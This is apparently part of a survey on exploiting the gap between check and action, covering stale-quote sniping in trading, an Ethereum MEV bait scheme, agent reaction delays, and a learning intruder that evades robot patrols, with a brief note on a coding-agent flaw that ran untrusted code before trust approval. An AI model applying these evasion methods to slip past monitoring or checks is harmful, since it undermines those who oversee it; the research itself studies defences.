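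There is little research on these gaps. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to TOCTOU, those by Jiang and colleagues and by Lilienthal and Hong. But Rashidi sees the same fault elsewhere, such as in permissions that outlast their task and add-ons that a user approves once and never reviews. In a related flaw, versions of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code before 1.0.111 could run code from an untrusted project before the user had said whether to trust it.

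### How a fast trader picks off an old price

Stock exchanges already let people attach a condition to an action. A trader can offer to buy a share for no more than £10, and the exchange enforces that limit when the trade happens. The condition covers the price but not the trader's reasons for choosing it, which faster traders can exploit.

A market maker is a firm that constantly offers both to buy and to sell a share, and earns the difference between the two prices. Suppose it offers to buy at £9.99 and sell at £10.01. News then raises the share's value to £10.05. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer to sell at £10.01, while other traders rush to accept it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's message arrives first, the market maker has to sell at that price and loses 4 pence a share. Traders call this "picking off" or "sniping"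 a stale quote.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* that this would happen even if everyone were equally fast, though a slow market maker would lose more often. Suppose N firms see the news at the same instant. One is the market maker, and the other N − 1 try to accept its old offer. Each firm is equally likely to act first, so the market maker cancels in time with probability 1/N. With ten firms, it loses nine times out of ten.

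A simplified version of their model shows who pays for this. Suppose ordinary investors make λ trades an hour, and the market maker earns h on each, where h is half the difference between its two prices. The share's value jumps j times an hour, and each stale quote that someone picks off costs L. Per share traded, the market maker earns λh − jL(N − 1)/N an hour, and each of the other firms earns jL/N. Any firm can choose either role, so competition makes the two equally profitable:

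λh − jL(N − 1)/N = jL/N, which gives λh = jL

The result doesn't depend on the number of firms, or on their speed as long as they all have the same equipment. In the example, suppose that investors make eight trades an hour and the value jumps by 5 pence twice an hour. Each pick-off costs 5 − h pence, so 8h = 2(5 − h), and h is 1 penny. Investors pay an extra penny a share on every trade to cover losses from public news.

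*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2022) measured these races with message records from the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary trading records show only the winner of a race, but the messages also include failed attempts to trade or cancel. For shares in the FTSE 100, a race happened about once a minute per company. Races most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. They made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

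The average race was worth only about half the smallest possible price change. The researchers estimate that races together cost traders about 0.005% of the value they trade, or 50 pence on £10,000. If other stock markets resemble London's, that comes to around $5 billion a year worldwide.

### Changing the exchange's clock

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for a short period, such as a tenth of a second, without showing them to other traders. It would then match them all at once at a single price.

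A market maker could withdraw an old offer at any time before the auction closed. Suppose the auctions are τ apart and a fast trader is ahead of the market maker by δ. The fast trader gains an advantage only if the news comes so late that they can react before the close and the market maker can't. For news at a random moment, the chance of that is

δ / τ

If the fast trader is ahead by a tenth of a millisecond and the auctions are a tenth of a second apart, this happens one time in 1,000. Even then, several fast traders would probably want the same shares. Because arriving first would no longer count, they would have to outbid one another, which would raise the price towards the share's new value.

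Page validation and the auction both leave a small gap between check and action. Page validation only makes it harder for an opponent to act in time, while the auction also changes what the opponent can gain by doing so.

One objection to holding auctions at intervals is that every order would have to wait, on average for half the interval. Most people would never notice a wait of 0.05 seconds, but a firm that trades on two exchanges might have to wait on one while the price moved on the other. If only one exchange adopted auctions, it could also lose business to exchanges that trade continuously. Budish, Lee and Shim, in *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, add that exchanges make money by selling fast connections and data, so they have little reason to end the race for speed.

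The design also protects traders only if they lag their opponents by less than the time between auctions. A browser agent that needs 10 seconds to respond to news would still have its old offers in the next hundred auctions. Auctions don't help a market maker whose opponent has better information, not just a faster connection.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that removing these races would reduce the cost of trading by 17% on a standard measure. The estimate uses data on races under the present rules, so it assumes that traders would not find another way to profit from speed. It is still much better evidence than exists for browser agents, because it comes from real opponents with money at stake.

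### The trading bots of April 2023

Some trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain lost about $25 million in 12 seconds when someone changed the trades around theirs. On Ethereum, new transactions wait in a public queue until a computer called a validator adds the next block of transactions to the chain. Bots watch the queue for large purchases, then arrange to buy the same token just before such a purchase and sell just after, once it has pushed up the price. Traders call this a sandwich. It is one form of maximal extractable value (MEV), the profit available from choosing which transactions go into a block and in what order. According to Fortune (2024), many people in the industry find MEV distasteful, but it isn't illegal.

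Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, ran a validator. According to BTC-ECHO's *Ethereum*, they placed eight purchases in the queue as bait, timed for when their validator was due to produce a block. Normally, an intermediary called a relay hides a block's contents from the validator until the validator commits to publishing it unchanged. The brothers used a flaw in the relay to see the bots' trades early. They then published a different block that kept the bots' purchases but replaced the bait with the brothers' own sales. The bots bought at inflated prices and were left with almost worthless tokens.

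This fits the TOCTOU pattern closely. The bots checked that a large purchase was coming and committed to trades that made sense only if it went ahead. The purchase then disappeared, but their trades remained valid. Being faster would not have made the bots safer, because they could no longer withdraw their trades. A relay that checked properly could have protected them, as could trades that took effect only if the expected purchase did too.

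The bots were also predictable, and the bait worked only because the brothers knew how the bots would respond. The system's own penalty was far too small to discourage them. UA.News' *US court acquits brothers in $25M Ethereum case*, which relays a CoinDesk report, puts the penalty at about 1 ether, the blockchain's currency.

US prosecutors charged the brothers in May 2024 with wire fraud and conspiracy. According to Mondaq's *From MIT To Federal Trial*, prosecutors argued before the trial that the brothers had misled other participants in the network, and the defence replied that Ethereum's own rules permitted what they had done. The trial ended without a verdict in November 2025, after the jury deliberated for three days. Prosecutors then asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025).

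Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on 16 November 2026 without a second trial, and UA.News reports that her decision also provides for closing the case. She found that prosecutors had not proved a material false statement, which wire fraud requires. She reasoned that the bait made no promise to anyone, and that the false information sent to the relay could not have influenced it because the relay never checked that information.

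Protos' *Code is Law* quotes her description of Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". She accepted that the scheme may have frustrated the purpose of the relay software, but on her reading the brothers were not guilty of fraud for exploiting the software's failure to make a check it should have made. She did not rule on whether the scheme was right or whether it broke some other law. People who run agents in such a system can't rely on a fraud charge to protect them if the software doesn't enforce its own rules.

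## Whether reacting faster closes the gap

An agent that loses because it acts on old information should lose less often if it reacts sooner, but how much this helps depends on how long it has to respond. Cutting a delay from 12 frames to 9 doesn't help if the agent has to respond within 8, and a response that arrives in time can still be a bad one. *Footsies*, the stripped-down fighting game, is a useful first example because every attack has a fixed length.

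### What a fighter can answer on sight

Each player in *Footsies* has two ordinary attacks and two special ones. A special attack wins the round if it lands, but the player usually has to charge it first by holding down the attack button for a second. The opponent cannot see that the player is charging.

An attack's startup is the time the opponent has to block it, and its recovery is the time the opponent has to punish a miss. McDonald and colleagues compare these windows with the agent's delay. The wait for the agent's next look, at every fourth frame, can add up to 4 frames. With a delay of D frames and a window of W frames, the agent can respond in time:

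- always, if D + 4 ≤ W
- sometimes, if D ≤ W < D + 4
- never, if W < D

This gives the following results for the default delay of 8 frames and for a delay of 12:

| Attack | Startup | Recovery | Block, delay 8 | Block, delay 12 | Punish, delay 8 | Punish, delay 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 4 | 16 | Never | Never | Always | Always |
| Directional | 3 | 15 | Never | Never | Always | Sometimes |
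| Neutral special | 11 | 29 | Sometimes | Never | Always | Always |
| Directional special | 2 | 47 | Never | Never | Always | Always |

At the default delay, an agent can block only the neutral special on sight. It has 3 frames to spare if it sees the attack at once, but is 1 frame late in the worst case. Halving the delay to 4 frames would let it always block the neutral special and sometimes block the neutral attack, but the other two would still be too fast. Even with no delay, an agent that looks every 4 frames would sometimes fail to block those two. An average person needs about a quarter of a second, or 15 frames, to react and couldn't block any of the four on sight, so players have to guess when an attack is coming.

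Punishing a miss is harder than the table suggests, because the rule doesn't count the startup of the punisher's own attack. An ordinary attack needs at least 3 frames. With a delay of 8, the worst case is 8 + 4 + 3 = 15 frames, which uses up the whole recovery of the directional attack. With a delay of 12, the counter-attack takes 15 frames at best and 19 at worst, so an agent would often fail to punish either ordinary attack. However, an agent gains another 6 frames if it can tell from the start that an ordinary attack will fall short, because it doesn't have to wait for the miss.

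McDonald and colleagues also trained agents by self-play with reaction delays of 0 and 12 frames, in five runs each. The agents with no delay won more often against an opponent that pressed buttons at random. But they failed against one that stood still, while the delayed agents beat it almost every time. The agents with no delay had learned to do little except respond to attacks, so they had no useful response to an opponent that never attacked.

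The agents probably learned this because both players in training could react instantly, which made it dangerous to attack first. The motionless opponent never attacked, so every game the agents failed to win ended in a draw at the time limit, after about four and a half minutes. A draw scores 0, which is also the expected result of an even contest when both sides play optimally, so the opponent gained nothing by standing still.

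The experiment therefore shows that removing the delay changes what agents learn, and not always for the better. It doesn't show whether agents without the delay were easier or harder to exploit, because both players always had the same delay and the only opponents in this comparison were a random one and a motionless one.

### Robots that look more often

A robot's designer can't set its reaction delay to zero, as a game designer can, but can shorten it by having the robot look more often, compute its next plan while it is still moving, or use a method that produces actions sooner. Li and colleagues tried all three with a robot arm that had to pick a red cube from a conveyor belt and put it in a bowl.

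Looking more often helped only one of two saved versions of the policy, because the other started each chunk too slowly. In 45 trials at each setting, the first version succeeded 71% of the time at its best horizon and the second 67%. That is a difference of two trials, which could easily be chance.

Computing while moving made a much bigger difference. With an execution horizon of s = 10 and 20 trials per method, policies that stopped to compute succeeded 4 times (20%), and those that kept moving succeeded 12 to 15 times (60% to 75%). A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

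Fresher information explains little of that gap, because the images are equally old in both arrangements when the robot acts on them. The robot that keeps moving takes images slightly more often, so it can notice a change slightly sooner, but it benefits more from not standing still while the cube moves away. A request to the policy took about 0.145 seconds on this task. A robot that paused that long after every half-second of movement would be still for more than a fifth of the time, and with s = 5 for more than a third. Some of the methods that kept the robot moving also joined successive plans more smoothly, so the improvement may not all come from removing the pauses.

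Producing actions sooner did not help by itself. In a separate test with stationary objects, a method called FASTER delivered its first action in about 0.1 seconds, compared with about 0.33 seconds for the chunk-joining method of Black and colleagues, but the two did equally well on the conveyor belt. The best method was ABPolicy, which fits each plan to a smooth curve that continues the robot's recent movement. Li and colleagues conclude that a jump between plans can hurt performance more than faster computing helps it.

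The one change Li and colleagues found that helped every method when the belt ran at 5 centimetres a second was raising the rate from 20 actions a second to 30. ABPolicy went from 2 successes in 15 trials to 14, and FASTER from none to 5. They point out that the robot then finishes each chunk sooner and looks again before the cube has moved as far. But the actions were positions to move to, taken from demonstrations at 20 actions a second, so the arm also moved 50% faster. As with the table tennis robot Ace, it is hard to separate the effect of old information from that of a slow arm.

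The researchers also gave a policy information about how objects had been moving, so that it could anticipate where the cube would be. This policy succeeded in 60% to 70% of trials at every horizon they tested when it did not stop to compute, but in 20% at s = 10 when it did. Anticipation therefore seems to need prompt execution as well, at least on the belt. The policy did worse than the ordinary one at catching a rolling can.

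### Knowing when to abandon a plan

A robot could avoid choosing between long and short plans by following a plan until something goes wrong. Li and colleagues tested one such method, Adaptive Action Chunking, which generates 20 candidate plans from the same image and measures how much they differ. If they differ a lot, the robot carries out fewer actions before it looks again. In 45 trials per setting, the method never beat the best fixed horizon, and it failed on both the stationary belt and the fast one.

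Pan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Corrector*, had much more success with a different signal. Their method works as follows:

1. A small neural network, trained on demonstrations, predicts how the camera's view should change after an action.
2. During the plan, the software compares this prediction with how the view really changes. It computes a score E = 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the predicted and actual changes, represented as lists of numbers. The score is 0 if they point the same way and 2 if they point in opposite directions.
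3. The software finds the median of the last 15 scores and how far scores typically lie from it. If E exceeds the median by more than three times that distance for five steps in a row, the robot drops the rest of its plan.
4. The policy computes a new plan, and the software steers it towards movements that should undo the drift.

They tested this on a real robot arm. Once in each trial, a person moved the object or its destination just as the robot was about to grasp, place or insert something. Success rose from 24 of 60 trials (40%) to 41 (68.3%). When nobody interfered, success at simple pick-and-place tasks rose only from 70% to 78.3%.

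The two methods differ most in what they measure. One measures disagreement between plans made from the same image, which cannot show what has changed since the robot took that image. The plans may agree on how to grasp a cube that is about to move, or disagree because several grasps are equally good. The monitor in Pan and colleagues' method uses new images, so it can detect that a cube has moved.

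Generating the extra plans roughly doubled the wait for the first action, from about 0.14 to 0.285 seconds. The monitor takes about 0.027 seconds per check, but it runs while the robot is moving, so it adds almost no waiting.

Part of the disagreement could also come from the comparisons. Li and colleagues compared their adaptive method with the best fixed horizon, while Pan and colleagues usually compared the same horizon with and without the monitor. But in the MetaWorld simulator, with the same kind of policy, the monitor still raised success from 64.5% to 72.4% at the best fixed horizon Pan and colleagues tried. The simulator pauses while the policy computes, so this result leaves out computing delays.

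An adaptive method can also work without new images. *ChunkTrust* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) chooses how much of a plan to carry out by checking how steady the plan was while the policy generated it and how well it continues the robot's recent movement. This raised the success rate by 6.8 percentage points across 50 simulated tasks. Unlike Adaptive Action Chunking, the method needs only one plan. But it sets the number of actions before the robot starts them, so it would not adjust if an opponent moved something a moment later.

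Even a monitor that watches continuously leaves a gap. At 10 actions a second, five bad scores in a row take about 0.4 seconds, and making a new plan takes another 0.24, so the robot starts to correct itself roughly 0.64 seconds after the mismatch appears. That is far better than the 5 seconds it would take to finish a plan of 50 actions, but an opponent could still do a lot in 0.64 seconds. Removing the wait for repeated bad scores would make the robot react faster, but harmless changes would then interrupt it more easily, a weakness shared by web agents that check a page before they click.

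Pan and colleagues also tested how much of the benefit came from renewing the plan with a fresh observation and how much came from steering the new plan. They ran each method for 2,500 simulated episodes, with the robot computing as it moved. Renewing the plan about every 26 actions gave a success rate of 61.3%. Renewing it when the monitor detected a problem gave 62.4%, a difference within the margin of error. When the software also steered the new plan, success rose to 67.1%. Steering in a random direction did not help. So when the robot could compute while moving, renewing the plan at the right moment added little unless the software also steered the new plan.

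### When fresh information comes too late

A robot that has made mistakes may be in a bad position by the time it gets accurate information. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patch Removal*, tested this by adding a small patterned patch to a simulated robot's camera images to make the robot choose wrong actions. They removed the patch after different lengths of time and let the same policy continue with normal images.

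The robot carried out eight actions per chunk at 20 actions a second, so each chunk lasted 0.4 seconds. On a set of long tasks, it finished 70.7% if the patch disappeared one chunk after it began to affect the robot's actions, and 36.2% if the patch disappeared after five chunks, or two seconds. A robot that had never seen the patch finished all of these tasks in the same remaining time. On a second set of tasks, success fell from 93.5% after one chunk to 39.3% after five.

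The designed patch must have pushed the robot into positions that were unusually hard to recover from, although the researchers have not worked out why. Two seconds of errors alone do not explain the damage. When Wu and colleagues gave the robot errors of the same size in random directions, it still finished 89.9% of the long tasks. It finished 87% when the errors all pointed in one direction, and 95.7% when a meaningless patch covered the same part of the image. No object left the workspace, and the robot failed because it ran out of time.

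They then trained an addition to the policy that helps it act correctly while the patch is still visible. On the long tasks, switching it on after one chunk raised success from 7.7% to 47.4%, but switching it on after five raised success only to 20.5%. On the other tasks, success rose from 21.4% to 88.1% with a one-chunk delay and to 39.3% with a five-chunk delay. Two similar training methods gave about the same results, so the length of the delay mattered more than the choice of method. Each run had fewer than 30 episodes, but the effect of waiting was large on both sets of tasks.

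Reacting quickly helps partly because it limits how much damage builds up. New observations stop the robot from acting on false information, but they don't put its arm back where it was.

None of these robots faced a strategic opponent. Li and colleagues used moving belts, a cup pulled on a rope and a can rolled by hand. Pan and colleagues had a person move an object at a difficult moment, but only once per trial and never so far that the robot could not recover. Wu and colleagues used an adversarial patch, but it stayed in the image until they removed it and did not respond to the robot.

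### Small fast models against large slow ones

Language models provide a more direct test because they can play against each other. A large model usually makes better decisions than a small one but takes longer. In *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had each pair of Qwen2.5 models play 40 matches of *Street Fighter*.

The best player was a 3-billion-parameter model that responded in 195 milliseconds. It rated higher than 7-billion-parameter models that took 354 to 394 milliseconds, and higher than a 1.5-billion-parameter model that took only 142. A character is committed to each action for about 200 milliseconds, so a model gains nothing by responding faster than that.

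The researchers also made several faster versions of the 3-billion-parameter model by storing its numbers less precisely. They matched each version with the original, which took 349 milliseconds to respond:

| Response time of the faster version | Matches it won |
|---|---|
| 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 200 ms | 80% |
| 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 153 ms | 0% |

The first row is the best evidence here that speed itself wins games. The model in that row stores its numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which usually has almost no effect on quality. It won 29 of 40 matches, and two equally good players would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. But it also made about 57% more decisions per second, so fresher information may not be the only reason it won. In the lower rows, the model got faster but its decisions got worse, until it lost every match.

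Kang and colleagues found a different balance between speed and decision quality in a trading simulation, which gave better prices to models that responded sooner to a profitable opening. The best performer, a model with 14 billion parameters, took 713 milliseconds to respond and gained 26.5% in a day. At its original precision, the same model took 1,302 milliseconds and gained 17.2%. A 7-billion-parameter model was faster than either but lost money. When the researchers cut its response time from 619 to 394 milliseconds, its loss grew from 3.3% to 12.9%. Faster trading seems to have helped the model that made good decisions and hurt the one that made bad ones. The simulation covered only two shares on one day in August 2024 and set the reward for speed by a formula, so the size of these gains is a poor guide to real markets.

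More recent models face the same choice. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) tested models on simulated jobs in which the right decision keeps changing. In one, software must pause a call recording while a customer reads out card details. The software follows the model's latest answer until a new one arrives, and the model's score is the share of time that answer is correct.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its lowest reasoning setting, answered correctly 99.9% of the time when speed didn't count. It typically took 2.35 seconds to respond, and its accuracy fell to 49.5% when the researchers counted the delay, averaged over fast and slow versions of the jobs. A much faster model called Jev responded in 0.23 seconds. Its accuracy was 62.4% when speed didn't count and 58.5% when it did.

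Lin and Wang derive a simple approximation for this score. Suppose a model's answers are right with probability U and arrive L seconds late, and the right answer changes every T seconds on average. If the delay is shorter than the time between changes, the score is roughly

U × (1 − L/T)

In the slowest version of the jobs, the right answer changed about every 21 seconds. For that version, the formula predicts 89% for Astra and 62% for Jev, close to the measured 87.5% and 61.6%. The two models should do equally well when the right answer changes about every 6 seconds. If it changes more often, Jev, the faster model, is the better choice despite its mistakes.

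A designer can also combine a fast model with a slower one. In the best combination that Lin and Wang tested, a fast model answered first and Astra corrected it when necessary, which raised the score from 63.4% for the fast model alone to 69.5%. They calculated these results from separate recordings rather than by running the models together. The benefit depends on how the models are combined. With Jev as the fast model and a new update every second, letting late corrections replace newer answers reduced the score from 56.7% to 49.4%, which was worse than using Jev alone.

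Lin and Wang fixed in advance when the right answer would change, but an opponent could choose the timing. If an opponent changed the right answer every 2 seconds, Astra's answers would almost always be out of date, because each would arrive after the next change. To do the same to Jev, the opponent would have to make a change at least every 0.23 seconds. Faster reactions therefore protect an agent only from opponents who cannot make changes that quickly.

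## What an opponent must know, and how reliably it then succeeds

An opponent who can choose when to strike must also know which moments are good. Patrol theory usually assumes that they do. *Patrol Security Game* (2024) sorts attackers by what they can see: every arrival of the patroller at any site, only the patroller's departure from one chosen site, or nothing. In all three cases the attacker knows the patrol's strategy before the game begins. *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (2026) assumes a worst-case attacker who knows the policy but never the patroller's current location.

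A real intruder is more likely to have the opposite problem. They can see the robots, but nobody has told them the rule.

An attacker may gain a lot just by seeing whether the patroller is at the planned target. Alpern, Chleboun and Katsikas (2019), in *The Uniformed Patroller Game*, study an attacker who has only this information. In some of their models, it cuts the number of attacks the patroller stops by a factor of four. The attacker should usually wait one period after the patroller leaves and start the attack in the second. An earlier version of the paper found that on several networks the attacker's best strategy needs no knowledge of how the patroller moves.

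An attacker gains less from watching patrols that set out at random times over a long period. If the defender has a fixed number of patrols to send, the attacker can count the ones that have passed and estimate how many are left. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (2019) proves that counting helps very little when the defender plans over a period far longer than the attacker can wait.

### How quickly people find the gap

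In *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, Agmon, Sadov and colleagues had 68 computer-science students play the intruder against four simulated robots circling a treasure. The students first chose an entry point from a still picture, then chose again after watching the robots for five seconds. In the last stage, they could make as many attempts as they liked in three minutes and saw whether each one worked.

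In two of the last-stage games, the robots never turned round. Random clicking would have succeeded only 6% or 8% of the time, because a robot reached nearly every segment before an intruder could finish. After the first 30 seconds, the students got through about 80% of the time. They had no inside knowledge, but unlike a burglar, they could fail without penalty and got immediate feedback.

Randomness slowed people down considerably. In a second experiment in *Adversarial Uncertainty in Multi-Robot Patrol*, Agmon, Kraus and colleagues let 71 students watch each randomly turning patrol for a minute and make one attempt, without feedback. In pilot runs, people who watched for only 5 or 30 seconds had chosen arbitrarily. Even after a minute, only about 29% of players found the weakest segment of the patrol designed to counter a fully informed intruder.

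That patrol, which was designed for the worst case and went straight on with probability 0.70 at each step, did poorly against these half-informed players. A patrol that went straight on with probability 0.93 caught only 11% of intruders at its weakest point, compared with 24% for the first patrol, but it caught far more elsewhere. Half the players chose one of its three weakest segments, where it caught 34% on average, and it caught 83% in the others. If players spread evenly within each group of segments, the second patrol would catch nearly 60% of them and the first would catch just over 40%.

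Simple statistics explain why a minute is too short. An observer who counts turns over n steps can estimate the probability p of going straight to within about

±1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

With p = 0.7, the margin of error is 12 percentage points after 60 steps and 4 points after 600. An opponent has only one such probability to learn for a perimeter patrol, but a separate set for every junction when the patrol covers a building.

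### An intruder that learns on the job

A program can watch a whole building at once. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (Ward, Bott and colleagues, 2025) describes one that starts each attempt without information about the map or the patrol, watches for a limited time and then attacks once.

They recorded simulated patrols with four strategies, on three maps, with teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots. For each of these 60 combinations they made 50 recordings, each an hour long. An intruder succeeded if no robot visited its chosen place for the attack length, L, which was 30, 90 or 180 seconds. It had 300, 1,200 or 3,600 seconds in all. Ward and colleagues compared five kinds of intruder:

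| Intruder | What it does | Success, 300 s | Success, 1,200 s | Success, 3,600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Attacks a random place at a random time | 53% | 53% | 52% |
| Follower | Attacks the first place it sees a robot leave, at once | 37% | 37% | 38% |
| Older learner | Estimates which situations favour an attack | 47% | 51% | 56% |
| New learner | Trains a neural network while it watches | 60% | 71% | 76% |
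| Perfect foresight | Knows where every robot will go | 94% | 96% | 97% |

The new learner doesn't have to attack in order to find out whether an attack would have worked. It proceeds as follows:

1. At every time step it notes three numbers for each place: how near the robots are, how fast they are approaching and how long the place has gone without a visit.
2. It waits for L seconds and looks back. If no robot came in that time, it labels the old observation a success, and otherwise a failure.
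3. It trains a small network on a few of these labelled observations at every step. The network takes in a short history of the three numbers and predicts, for each place, whether an attack started now would succeed.
4. It uses the network's past predictions to estimate q, the chance that the network will see an opening at any given step. It then works out how likely it is to see at least one in the time that remains.
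5. When at least half the time has gone and that likelihood has dropped below 0.999, it becomes ready, and it attacks as soon as the network predicts success.

If the steps were independent and an intruder had probability q of seeing an opening at each one, its chance of seeing at least one opening in the n usable steps left would be 1 − (1 − q)^n. For a 99.9% chance, an intruder that sees an opening at 1% of steps would have to finish learning with about 690 steps left. If it saw one at 5% of steps, it could keep learning until about 135 were left.

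Ward and colleagues report successes for the learner in one setting that does not fit these rules. With 300 seconds in total and an attack length of 180, the first label arrives after 180 seconds, which leaves only 120 seconds for an attack that takes 180. Some attacks presumably ran past the deadline, so the 60% figure is less certain than the other two.

The learner's success rate fell from 91% against one robot to 44% against twelve, while the success rate of random attacks fell from 82% to 25%. Learning therefore added 9 percentage points against a single robot, which leaves most places empty most of the time, and 19 against twelve. The learner's success rate also fell as attacks got longer, from 88% for 30-second attacks to 49% for 180-second ones.

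The intruder with perfect foresight still succeeded 89% of the time against twelve robots. So most recordings had a usable gap, and the learner found one in about half of those. No real intruder could match perfect foresight against a random patrol, because it would have to know the robots' choices before they made them.

The learner also had some unrealistic advantages. It saw every robot at every moment and could appear anywhere without warning. The patrols were recordings, so the robots could not respond to it. A real intruder would have to watch a whole building unnoticed for up to an hour.

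### Why the random patrol did worst

In three of the four strategies, the robots try to visit every place often. In DTAP they hold auctions to share out the places, in ER they predict which places will have gone longest without a visit, and in CBLS they learn as they patrol. In the fourth, RAND, each robot picks its next place at random from the neighbouring places that no other robot has claimed.

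| Patrol strategy | Random intruder | Follower | New learner | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP | 42% | 57% | 64% | 86% |
| ER | 52% | 42% | 66% | 99% |
| CBLS | 57% | 25% | 71% | 99% |
| RAND | 60% | 25% | 74% | 100% |

The learner did best against the random patrol, although it could not predict the robots' choices. Ward and colleagues attribute this to the robots sometimes leaving large areas unvisited for a long time, with none of them nearby. If no robot could arrive within L seconds, the learner didn't need to know where one would turn next. The guard who visits a door at memoryless times has the same weakness.

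The random patrol was the easiest to beat even without learning. Random attacks succeeded 60% of the time against it and 42% against DTAP. Learning raised the success rate by 14 points against the random patrol and 22 points against DTAP. This suggests that DTAP had more patterns to learn but left fewer gaps to exploit, and that better coverage mattered more than unpredictability. The learner also gained 14 points against ER and CBLS, so the random patrol was no better than they were at hiding useful patterns.

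Attacking right behind a robot works if the robot keeps going in one direction, and the follower did fairly well with it against DTAP. It does not work in general, because under the other strategies robots often went straight back to the place they had just left.

These results are stronger evidence against poorly designed randomness than against randomness in general. RAND is not designed to balance surprise against coverage, unlike the perimeter patrols of Agmon and colleagues, which do this through the choice of how often to turn. Ward and colleagues did not test a patrol of that kind.

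### What 25 recordings can show

Ward and colleagues also ran their intruders on recordings of three real robots, which patrolled an office with the random strategy. They had 25 windows of 20 minutes each. With 1,200 seconds available, the intruders succeeded in the following numbers of windows:

| Attack length | Random | Follower | New learner | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 20 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
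| 90 seconds | 18 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 21 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| 180 seconds | 14 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

A perfect score does not prove that an attack always works. If its true success rate is r, the chance of n successes in n independent trials is r^n. The usual 95% interval extends down to the rate at which that chance is only 2.5%:

r^n = 0.025, which gives r = 0.025^(1/n)

The lower limit on the success rate is about 86% for 25 successes in 25 trials, and about 69% for 10 in 10. An attack that fails one time in eight could still succeed in all 25 trials. A claim of at least 95% reliability would require 72 successes in a row, and a claim of at least 99% would require about 370.

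The follower's perfect score may also overstate its reliability, because it is the best of many results. With 300 seconds available, the same rule succeeded in 23 of 25 windows. It attacks the first place it sees a robot leave, so the extra time should not affect it, and the difference is probably due to chance.

The learner succeeded in three more windows than random attacks did at each attack length, which is weak evidence on its own. Suppose the learner succeeded in every window where the random intruder did, plus three more. If the two were equally good, all three differing windows would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The results for the three attack lengths can't simply be added together, because they all use the same 25 windows. The much larger simulation is better evidence that the learner has an advantage.

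All these calculations assume that the windows are independent, which is doubtful. Ward and colleagues cut them from longer runs to vary the starting positions, and they do not say how many runs there were. Windows from the same run may share a blocked corridor or slow robot. If the 25 windows came from five runs, and every window in a run had the same outcome, there would be only five independent trials, and the lower limit for a perfect score would fall from 86% to 48%. The simulated recordings also came from longer runs, but there were 3,000 of them across 60 different combinations, so a few odd runs would matter much less.

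The learner is a real threat but not a reliable one when judged over many trials in which it does not choose the agent's state. With an hour to prepare, it failed about one time in four. That might be good enough for an attacker who loses nothing by failing, such as a program that can try again the next day, but it would be too risky for a burglar.

### Knowledge that arrives too late

Ward's intruder loses only time by watching, because the patrol does not react to its presence. But in a chase, an opponent has to act while it is still learning, and every move changes the situation it has learned about.

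*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated pursuit. Two pursuers, one flying above the buildings and one at ground level, try to catch an evader before it reaches its destination. Obstacles often hide the evader, and a chase lasts at most 100 steps.

The evader uses one of nine policies that differ in their level of reasoning. At level 0, it follows a simple mixture of shortest paths and random moves. Each higher level is trained to respond to an opponent one level lower, which game theorists call level-k reasoning. The pursuers also have nine policies, each trained as the best response to one of the evader's. They know all of this but not which policy the evader is using, and the evader never changes its policy during a chase.

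Pursuers that used the response matching the evader's level from the start won more often than those that used other responses, by 32% on average. But a program that learned to choose among the nine policies purely by reward scored 11.2% higher than the better of two programs that first identified the evader's level and then switched to the matching response. Late in a chase, the reward-trained program chose the matching response no more often than chance.

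Kalanther and colleagues then told the pursuers the evader's true level after a set number of steps, and had them use the matching response from then on. The pursuers' performance fell steeply as the delay grew. When the delay was long enough, they did worse than the reward-trained program, even though that program never learned the evader's level for certain.

That last comparison is less striking than it sounds, because until the pursuers learned the true level, they relied on one of the identifying programs, which did worse than the reward-trained program anyway. With a long enough delay, the result was bound to approach that of the identifying programs. The steep early decline is more informative, although it has at least two causes. Pursuers who learn the level late have less of the chase left in which to use it. Each response was also trained from the usual starting positions, so it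 may be a poor choice once other policies have led the pursuers into unfamiliar positions.

An opponent that knows an agent's policy must also be in position to exploit a gap in its timing. For example, a fighter who recognises a missed punch can't answer it if they are standing too far away.

### Patrols meant to mislead an observer

A patrol can try to mislead an intruder who learns by watching. In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) give the robot hidden states, so its next move depends on both where it is and something the observer is not tracking, such as the direction it came from. They prove that an observer who only counts how often the robot moves from one place to another will end up with the wrong model, however long they watch.

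One example is a robot patrolling a corridor of four rooms. An intruder who counts its moves sees it go from room 2 to room 1 half the time and to room 3 half the time, and concludes that it wanders at random. A robot moving at random would need 4.2 steps on average to reach an intruder. The best patrol with hidden states needs only 2.6, so the intruder has less time than they think.

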